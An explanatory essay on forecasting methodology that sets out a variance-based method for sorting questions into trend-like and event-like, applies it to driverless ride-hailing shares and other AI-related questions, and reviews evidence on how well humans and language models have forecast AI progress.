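The objection is more serious when people draw conclusions about a whole subject from one wording of a question. A question writer who wants clear answers and plenty of data will tend to choose something like the list of 400 problems. If forecasters then predicted the share accurately every year, readers might conclude that AI's effect on mathematics is predictable, even though nobody had tested whether the same forecasters could predict a solution to P versus NP.

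## What should a forecaster do when the markers disagree?

The four markers can disagree even after a question writer has settled the wording. LEAP's question about the driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 looks trend-like on three of them. The share depends on many separate rides, people have been counting those rides for several years, and LEAP asked for a percentage, so there is no cutoff. The question looks event-like on the fourth, because an accident could lead regulators to take the cars off the road.

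Counting markers, which would make this question trend-like by three to one, is a poor rule because it ignores how much each marker matters. For example, suppose a total has a hundred equal, independent contributors, each with a σ of 20%. The total then has a σ of only 2%. If a proposed law has a 20% chance of halving the total, the law accounts for about 99% of the variance, however long the record is.

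Counting markers can also count the same fact twice. If one company provides nearly every driverless ride, there are few independent contributors, and that company's decisions are pivotal. Both markers suggest that the question is event-like, but both follow from the company's size. A better method is to estimate how much of the forecast's variance comes from each source of uncertainty, which puts the markers in the same units.

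### A procedure

1. Fix the exact outcome. Read the resolution criteria for the period, the data source and the judge.
2. List the contributors and their shares, and look for anything that could affect them all at once.
3. Find the record, either a time series or a base rate, and use it to make a first forecast with a spread.
4. Name the decisions and accidents that could flip the answer. For each, estimate how likely it is and what the outcome would be with and without it, then work out its share of the variance.
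5. If there is a cutoff, measure how many spreads it is from the forecast.

The order of the steps matters because the size of a decision can only be judged against the spread from step 3, and the spread used in step 5 must already include the decisions from step 4. The steps place the question on a scale from trend-like to event-like and give the forecaster a method suited to that position.

| Share of the variance from one decision, or a few linked ones | Position | Method |
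|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Trend-like | Extend the record, with a range that widens over time |
| 10% to 50% | In between | Extend the record, then mix in a second forecast in case the trend breaks |
| Over 50% | Event-like | Forecast the decision first, then the outcome under each choice |

Some questions have no usable record and no decision that stands out. A wide range is then the only honest forecast, whatever the label.

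*Classification and Method Selection*, a post about building a forecasting bot, describes a similar sorting step. The bot assigns each question to one of four types and applies the method for that type: events with a base rate, quantities with a time series, chains of conditions that must all hold, and events without precedent. If a question fits several types, such as whether the United States will recognize Taiwan before 2029, the bot usually starts from a base rate and adjusts it. According to the post, sorting has improved the bot's forecasts so far. But a single method is a poor fit for a quantity that has both good historical data and a real chance of breaking from its trend.

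### Driverless rides, step by step

The exact outcome is not fully clear, because LEAP asked for the share of trips "in the years 2027 and 2030", while its results describe the share by the end of 2030. If the share doubles every year and reaches 17.3% at the end of 2030, its average over that year is 12.5%.

The 0.27% starting point has a similar problem. Murphy and colleagues estimated it by dividing about 36,000 driverless rides a day by 13.6 million ride-hailing trips. They dated it to the end of 2024, but the 36,000 comes from a figure that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, reported in April 2025. Yearly doubling from April 2025 gives about 13.5% at the end of 2030 instead of 17.3%.

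In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview, Mayland describes checking early on whether the method behind the baseline matches the way LEAP will judge the answer. The baseline covers only Waymo, which is fairly open about its rides. Tesla, Uber and Lyft may be less open about theirs. If there are no credible reports, the institute will decide the answer with the help of at least three outside experts.

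The effective number of contributors depends on whether a forecaster counts cities or companies. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in September, including more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The ten areas with usable figures together have at least 3,600 cars, and the effective number of areas is about five. But *Automated Ride Hailing*, a presentation from a US national laboratory, describes one provider as dominating the American market, so the effective number of companies is close to one.

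Mayland looked at how quickly other technologies had spread and judged that driverless cars were near the start of the steep part of an S-curve. He assumed yearly doubling, based on Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis, which led him to median forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The experts' medians were 7.3% and 20%, while the median superforecaster gave only 8% for 2030. San Francisco's monthly counts covered less than three years, too short a record for a forecast more than five years ahead.

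Mayland looked for the pivotal decisions with a pre-mortem, which means imagining that the forecast has failed and asking why. The forecast might prove too high if an accident led to a regulatory backlash, or too low if regulators were relaxed and Elon Musk managed to turn many existing Teslas into driverless taxis almost overnight.

### The mixture forecast

A mixture forecast combines two ordinary forecasts. The trend holds with probability 1 − p and breaks with probability p. If the expected share is T when the trend holds and B when it breaks, and each forecast has a spread of s, then

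mean = (1 − p)T + pB

variance = s² + p(1 − p)(T − B)²

The s² term is the variance that would remain even if the forecaster knew whether the trend would break, and the rest comes from not knowing whether it will.

Suppose the share will be about 17% if the trend holds and 4% if it breaks, with a spread of 5 points in each case. Two years without growth would leave the share at roughly 4%, since each means one fewer doubling. If the probability of a break, p, is 0.2, the mean is 14.4%. The variance is 25 + 0.16 × 13² = 52, so the overall spread is 7.2 points. The possibility of a break contributes 27 of the 52, just over half, which puts the question just on the event-like side of the scale.

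| Chance of a break | Expected share | Spread | Break's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.7% | 5.3 points | 12% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 5.7 points | 24% |
| 10% | 15.7% | 6.3 points | 38% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 7.2 points | 52% |
| 40% | 11.8% | 8.1 points | 62% |

The forecaster doesn't need a precise value of p to choose a method. With these numbers, any p between about 2% and 18% puts the question in the middle of the scale, where the same method applies.

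LEAP's answer format would hide most of the break. If both forecasts follow bell curves, the possible break lowers the 25th percentile from 13.6% to 10.3%, but the 75th only from 20.4% to 19.4%. The larger change is further out, where the 10th percentile falls from 10.6% to 3.8%. (A bell curve centered on 4% also gives some probability to negative shares, so a real forecast should use a lopsided curve. The variance formula works for any shape.)

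Mayland's pre-mortem suggests adding a third possibility. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that driverless Teslas push the share to 35%, which leaves a 70% chance that the ordinary trend holds. The mean rises to 16.2% and the spread to 9.5 points. A forecaster who includes only the accident will therefore give a forecast that is too low and too narrow.

The result also depends heavily on s. Among LEAP's experts, the median 25th percentile for 2030 was 8% and the median 75th percentile was 35%. If one person gave that range, it would imply a spread of about 20 points, and the same break would account for only 6% of the variance. That share is probably too low, since such a wide range may already allow for a backlash. Still, someone who is very unsure how fast the use of driverless cars will grow has less reason to focus on a single accident.

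Each part of the mixture is a conditional forecast, an estimate of what will happen if something else happens first. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because if the trend holds, nobody will find out whether 4% was a good estimate for the case where it broke.

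### What counts as a break?

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, although nobody had crashed. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on November 5, and in a separate incident another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept operating on surface streets. Only five of its 13 areas had freeway rides before the pause, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

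This was the second halt of the year. The first followed similar incidents in May and lasted until late July. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) shows that it had little effect on ridership. Waymo's rides in California fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, then rose to 357,000 a week in September, 8% above the previous peak in April.

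At a yearly doubling, rides would have grown by 33% between April and September. Actual growth fell short of that by about 0.3 doublings, compared with two for the break in the mixture. Some of the shortfall may have had other causes, since growth was already slowing early in the year. If a forecaster counted every restriction as a break, p would be close to 1, but B would be barely lower than T. A forecaster therefore needs to define the break by its effect on the answer, such as a loss of at least two years' growth, before estimating p. A 20% chance of such a break by the end of 2030 is about 5% a year.

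Past decisions by regulators are a better basis for that estimate than crash statistics, even though there are few of them. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% more miles. The company also says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. The state still acted because of what it called "recurring incursions" into construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

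Some of those decisions have favored Waymo and others have not. In August another California agency, the Public Utilities Commission, approved its expansion into Sacramento and San Diego and across more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Federal safety officials are investigating whether its cars still pass stopped school buses after a 2025 software recall (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). A national order would be more serious than a state one, though California accounts for roughly two-thirds of Waymo's rides.

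### When the trend slows without breaking

By November 2026 the accident was no longer the main uncertainty. Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, or about 0.5% of US trips if the total was still 13.6 million a day. That is one doubling in 19 months. McKinsey's *Where to next?* puts US robotaxi rides at more than 450,000 a week around the start of 2026, so most of that growth came early. In California, rides in September were 50% higher than a year earlier.

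If the national share doubles every year, it will be about 9% at the end of 2030, close to the 8% that Goldman Sachs forecasts, but if it grows by 50% a year, it will be 2.8%. Unless other companies supply many of the rides, Waymo's rides would now have to quadruple in about 13 months to reach Mayland's 2.2% for 2027, and increase fourteenfold to reach the experts' 7.3%.

Suppose the two growth rates are equally likely, and there is a separate 20% chance of a break that cuts the final share to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Leaving other uncertainty aside, the break explains about 28% of the variance and the growth rate about 64%. The question has become more trend-like again, even though regulators intervened twice in the meantime. The forecaster should now spend more time on why growth slowed.

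Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, but that cars may also have been preparing for new areas or recovering from the freeway pause. If demand is limiting growth, more permits will not restore the old rate.

### Five live questions

The table applies the procedure to five questions as they stood in early December 2026.

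| Question | Kind | Deciding marker | Reason | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much electricity will the world's data centers use in 2030? | Trend-like | Many contributors | The largest owner has only about a quarter of AI computing | A likely shock to every company at once, such as a long halt in chip supply |
| What share of US ride-hailing trips will be driverless in 2030? | In between | Time series | Growth has slowed, and two freeway bans have not stopped it | A serious prospect of a national ban (event-like), or several operators of similar size (closer to trend-like) |
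| Will Congress enact a law on frontier AI, the most advanced models, by January 3, 2029? | Event-like | Pivotal decisions | None of three current proposals is law, and a few leaders control whether any gets a vote | Several serious bills that do not need the same people's approval |
| When will Anthropic release its next leading model? | Event-like | Pivotal decision | The company can hold a model back, and the government has delayed others | Years of releases on a published schedule |
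| How many AI incidents will a public database record in 2027? | Trend-like | Time series | Many separate incidents add up to the count | A new reporting law or a change in what counts |

A rough calculation supports the label for data centers. Suppose Google, the largest owner of AI computing, is equally likely to carry out all its plans for 2030 or only half of them. Even if AI used all data-center electricity, the two outcomes would differ by only about 12.5% of the world total. If other causes give the total a standard deviation of 20%, Google's decision explains 9% of the variance. A 10% chance of a chip shortage that cut the total by 40% would explain 26%, enough to move the question to the middle of the scale.

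A question about one region's electricity is more event-like, because a single site can affect the answer. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) forecasts where each large company will build and compares the demand with the local supply, which is a suitable approach for such questions.

The AI law requires several decisions in sequence. *Classification and Method Selection* handles such questions by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. It estimates the chance that JD Vance will be president on January 20, 2029 at about 27%, from five steps with probabilities of 92%, 66%, 98%, 45% and 99%. Suppose an AI bill has a 30% chance of getting out of committee, a 40% chance of then passing the first chamber, 50% for the second and 80% for the president's signature. Its chance of becoming law is then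 4.8%, not counting the possibility that its text passes inside another bill.

These decisions matter mostly in combination, as in a merger that needs two companies to agree. The committee's decision explains 12% of the variance, and all four decisions separately explain only 26% in total, so the scale includes a few linked decisions as well as single ones. A forecaster who checked only one decision at a time would put the bill in the middle of the scale and look for a trend to extend. But Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that methods that work for technical trends often fail on politics.

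### Where careful people would disagree

Two careful people could easily disagree about whether Anthropic's next release is trend-like or event-like. Suppose a routine release comes 75 days after the last one, about the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with a spread of 20 days. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the company or the government holds the model back for another six months. That small chance accounts for 61% of the variance, because rare, large delays add a lot to variance.

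The question is event-like by the rule, but someone who only wants the most likely date can use the gaps between past releases and will usually be within about three weeks. A customer planning a product launch might reasonably treat the release as trend-like, while an official worried about a dangerous model would study how the company decides. In this case, both should report the routine date and the chance of a long delay, because a single label leaves one of these out.

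Whether the incident count is trend-like depends on how stable the counting rules are. If incidents were independent, an expected count of 400 would have a standard deviation of only about 20. But one scandal can prompt journalists to look for similar cases, and a database's editors can widen their definition. Suppose other causes give the count a standard deviation of 20%. A 30% chance of a new definition that adds 50% more incidents would then account for 57% of the total variance, while a 5% chance would account for 23%. One forecaster might trust the editors to keep their rules, and another might expect them to add the reports that California's SB 53 now requires from large developers. They could settle much of this disagreement by asking the editors.

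A forecaster looking at driverless cars should count contributors separately for each kind of shock, by city for some and by company for others. A city's objections would affect rides in one area, a California ban would affect roughly two-thirds of the rides, and a fault in Waymo's software could affect all of them.

Forecasters who can't agree on a label can still compare the forecasts each method gives. In the original illustration, extending the trend gives an expected share of 17% and the mixture gives 14.4%, a difference that may not matter to someone who needs only a rough estimate. But the chance that the share ends up below 10% is 8% if the trend is certain to hold and 24% in the mixture. That difference matters more than the label to a city deciding how many human drivers it will still need in 2030.

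## Have the markers predicted which AI forecasts succeed?

If the markers work, forecasts should usually be more accurate on trend-like questions than on event-like ones. No published study seems to have tested this for AI by labeling questions with the four markers and then waiting for the answers. The existing evidence is indirect and mixed. Forecasters have predicted some AI trends well and missed others badly, mostly by underestimating progress.

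### What a fair test needs

To test the markers, someone has to label the questions before the answers are known, because a labeler who knows that the forecasts succeeded may be inclined to call the question trend-like. The test also needs a score that works for both yes-or-no and numerical questions, and enough outcomes that don't share a cause.

Neither calibration nor the raw Brier score is a suitable measure of forecasting success here, because a forecaster can do well on both by giving base rates for rare events. Crowds are also often calibrated. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about one million questions on four platforms, in which events given a p% chance happened about p% of the time.

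A better measure is how much a forecaster improves on a simple rule, such as giving the base rate or predicting no change:

relative error = forecaster's score / simple rule's score

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the later questions, the best model had an average Brier score of 0.183. A rule that gave every question the overall rate of "yes" answers scored 0.216. The model's relative error was therefore 0.183 / 0.216, or 0.85, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the rule.

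The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to quantities by adding up the Brier scores for every possible cutoff. A forecast of AI's share of electricity, for example, is scored on the probabilities it gives to the share exceeding 2%, exceeding 3%, and so on. If the forecaster gives a single number instead of a range, the score is the distance between that number and the outcome.

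*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores multiple-choice and numerical questions separately, then combines the results into head-to-head ratings like those in chess. The ratings rank forecasters but don't show which kind of question is easier.

### The closest thing to a test

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast eleven outcomes for 2025, seven of which were quantities. The last column of the table compares the median forecast with a rule that predicts no change.

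| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.04 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.56 |
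| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.77 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7.9 |

The other four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. These look event-like, because the answers depended on one company's judgment. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score on these three questions was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer, because OpenAI dropped that category.

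The apparent support for the markers comes from judging the forecasters against two different rules. The forecasters beat a prediction of no change on all five benchmarks but did no better than a coin toss on the ratings. Predicting no change on the ratings would have meant giving each higher rating a 0% chance, for a Brier score of 1. Relative to that score, the forecasters' error on the ratings is 0.26, the same as for OSWorld. Three decisions by one company are also too few to settle whether the markers work.

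Forecasters did worst on the question about public opinion, which has many contributors and a polling record. The polled share barely moved, so the record was a good guide, but forecasters expected a surge. Forecasters may not extend a record even when the markers are a reason to.

An earlier tournament, held in 2022, showed the same weakness. Its 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, weapons and other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Individual forecasters did not beat either a rule of no change or a rule that extended the current trend. The group's median was considerably more accurate but still did not clearly beat the trend rule. These results support the methods that the markers recommend. However, the institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events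 or slow-moving quantities, where simple rules do well.

### Technical forecasts and political ones

Nardo makes the most direct argument for the markers by comparing two well-known scenarios with what happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning and then develop into agents. It also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations, which Nardo counts as correct.

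The political and cultural forecasts did worse. Kokotajlo expected a big surge in AI propaganda, and has since said that it was smaller than he feared. He also expected the internet to split into ideological camps with their own software, and AI to shift people's political views. Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track. It also predicted that China would centralize its AI labs and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

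Nardo argues that forecasters predicted capabilities by taking steady growth curves seriously, and that no such curve exists for how Democrats will come to think about AI risk or whether the United States and China will negotiate. That fits the time-series marker well, but "technical" and "trend-like" are different categories. The size of a training run follows a trend, but the prediction that models would write notes to themselves was about an invention. The volume of propaganda, which Kokotajlo got wrong, isn't technical, but it has thousands of contributors.

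A simpler explanation for the political misses may be that the scenarios were written with too little attention to base rates. Most of the misses were predictions of dramatic changes that did not happen. A forecaster who always predicted no political change would have been right about the divided internet and about China.

The technical forecasts were also mixed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measured progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75% on preliminary data. At 65%, a development the scenario places 12 months after publication would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16.

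Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, ahead of the $18 billion the scenario predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 13. METR's time horizon was at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which curve you use, because the one originally published with the scenario contained an error.

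The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider both of these worse indicators.

### Trends that forecasters missed

The strongest evidence against the markers comes from questions where the record was already rising and the result still surprised nearly everyone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with the results. Todd writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025.

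| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but AI passed both forecasts a year early. He had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. The revenue forecast was much closer, about 10% below a level the companies reached with five months left, though the final error depends on revenue at the end of December.

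Nearly all these misses were too low. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Fewer forecasts were too high. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's median of $225 billion for revenue may prove too high.

FrontierMath counts against the claim that the kind of question determines whether a forecast succeeds. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey predicted the score at the end of 2025 almost exactly. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, made during 2025, was below the score that AI reached in December 2025. The benchmark and its history were the same, so the difference must come from the forecasters and the period.

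A small error in timing can also produce a large error in a predicted benchmark score. FrontierMath rose from about 40% to 94% in nine months, or about six percentage points a month. A forecaster who had the right curve but placed it six months late would have missed by about 36 points.

Older forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the results that occurred on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which scores on a mathematics benchmark were far into the upper tail of the forecasts. Machine learning researchers adjusted by the second year, but superforecasters continued to forecast too low.

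These misses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, because many share a cause. When labs find a better way to train models, scores rise on many tests at once, and revenue may follow. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in its survey are correlated, perhaps because the benchmarks measure the same underlying ability. Ten equally large errors with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair carry only as much information about the average error as 1.8 independent ones, by the formula for the variance of a total, and a hundred carry as much as 2.0.

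The direction of the errors is also misleading. If ten forecasts are each equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are too low is about 0.1%. If the errors follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the chance is about 9%. One bad guess about the overall pace of AI could therefore easily make all ten forecasts too low.

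A wrong guess about how fast AI will improve can also spoil event-like forecasts. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, partly because he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. So if every question depends on how fast AI improved in the same two years, even a large sample may not show a difference between trend-like and event-like questions.

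### Tests on language models

Tests of AI forecasters use many more questions, although few are about AI. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, divides its questions into two types that resemble trend-like and event-like. Its dataset questions come from time series such as economic statistics and share prices. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that a program turns each series into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a share price will be above its current level on a given date. Its market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern one-off events.

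Superforecasters did worse on dataset questions than on market questions, the opposite of what we would expect if dataset questions were trend-like and therefore easier. In results from ForecastBench (2025), their average Brier score was 0.118 on dataset questions and 0.074 on market questions. The general public also did worse on dataset questions, scoring 0.153 against 0.089. Some of the market questions had not resolved, so the benchmark compared those forecasts with the crowd's. On the 57 that have since resolved, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, puts the superforecasters' score at 0.083, which is still better than their score on dataset questions.

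The way ForecastBench builds its questions explains much of this. Its dataset questions often set the threshold at the current value, where it makes the outcome hardest to predict. Its market questions are often nearly settled already. Dominus found that half of them had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

Forecasters could also see that price. ForecastBench gives its own baseline models the market questions with and without the price. On an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50, the models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it. Copying the price would have scored 71. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A good score on market questions therefore mostly shows that the market price was accurate.

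The most recent results fit the markers slightly better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, one system ranked above them on market questions for the first time. The institute suggests that dataset questions suit AI because they involve looking up data and working out base rates. But the two results came only two months apart, the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, and many of the differences are within the margin of error.

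The split between dataset and market questions also only roughly matches the one between trend-like and event-like questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record counts as a market question. The totals also overstate the number of independent outcomes, because ForecastBench asks the same dataset question for several dates. In one sample, 200 dataset questions produced 591 answers. If a question's answers for three dates had a correlation of 0.7, they would provide only as much information as 1.25 independent answers.

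In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) compared accuracy by subject. They collected about 10,000 questions from prediction markets for January to July 2025 and used a language model to discard unsuitable ones and sort the rest into six subjects. Four models then answered 25 questions on each subject without searching the web. Their accuracy was 84% to 88% on geopolitics and 40% to 56% on finance.

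A simple reading of the markers suggests the opposite, since finance has long records and many contributors while geopolitics often depends on a few leaders. The other markers offer an explanation, though it is easy to find a marker that fits after seeing the result. One finance question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, when it was trading around 6,000. One trade policy question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, and a forecaster could do well by assuming that such a dramatic change would not happen.

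The samples are also small. GPT-5's 84% and 56% represent 21 and 14 correct answers out of 25, a gap of a little over two standard errors. Adding news articles raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions from 40% to 68%. The study's Brier scores are harder to trust than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had given each answer it chose at least a 50% chance, its score could not have been above 0.34 (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1). The scoring may have treated some models' confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes".

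In later work, Li and colleagues found larger differences in accuracy between subjects than between versions of Claude, but the ranking of subjects changed from version to version. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.10 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.23, making geopolitics the best subject for the first model and the worst for the second. If accuracy depended mainly on the kind of question, two similar models would probably not differ so much.

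A test on scientific advances gives the markers some support. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models about advances published after their training data ended. The models did no better than chance at predicting whether a particular advance would happen. They were better at dating advances in AI than in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine, perhaps because the AI questions included benchmark records. This evidence is weak, because across all the sciences every model dated advances less accurately than a rule that always guessed the average date.

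### Hindsight and the choice of questions

Nobody in these studies labeled questions by the four markers, so all such labels, including the ones used here for OpenAI's risk ratings, were applied after the fact. Someone who already knows whether the forecasts succeeded can choose the label that fits the result. For example, FrontierMath could be called trend-like because its record score has been rising, or event-like because a single model, OpenAI's o3, raised the record from 2% to 24% at the end of 2024.

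One remedy is to have two people label the questions separately without seeing the outcomes. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 questions, and each calls 70 of the 100 trend-like. They would agree on about 58 by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so they reached only 22 of the 42 possible agreements beyond chance. That would suggest the markers are too vague. Researchers could also give old questions to a language model whose training data ends before the answers were available.

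The choice of questions can make forecasts more successful on one kind of question than the other, even if the markers are useless. People who design AI benchmarks pick tasks that current models fail, so scores have room to rise. People who write political questions often ask about dramatic changes, most of which don't happen. A forecaster who always predicted rapid technical progress and no political change would have done well on both without understanding what makes a question predictable.

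New surveys could avoid some of these problems. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* set its questions about benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion in advance, and the answers will soon be available. Most of the year's results are already visible, so researchers can no longer label these questions without hindsight, but they could label the next set when it opens. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add numerical questions to ForecastBench in the fall of 2026, which would make it easier to compare numerical and yes-or-no questions from the same source.

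Even with good labels, readers tend to judge numerical forecasts more leniently than yes-or-no forecasts, such as those about China, which get no credit for being close. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. That is a large error, but readers may call the forecast roughly right because the company's revenue did grow very fast.

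Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading allows the measured forecasts to run late. With the same allowance, the forecast that China would centralize its labs was not clearly wrong when Nardo listed it as a failure on December 1. The forecast was for mid-2026, about 15 months after the scenario appeared. At 75% of the predicted pace, China would have until about December 2026, and at 65% it would have until about March 2027.

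A wrong yes-or-no answer is also weak evidence of bad forecasting unless we know the probability behind it. If a scenario makes ten political claims that each have a 60% chance of coming true, about four should fail. *AI 2027* describes the course of events its writers thought most likely, so a reader can't tell from the story whether they gave Chinese centralization a 40% chance or a 90% chance. A 40% forecast would be reasonable even though it failed, while a 90% forecast would be a serious mistake.
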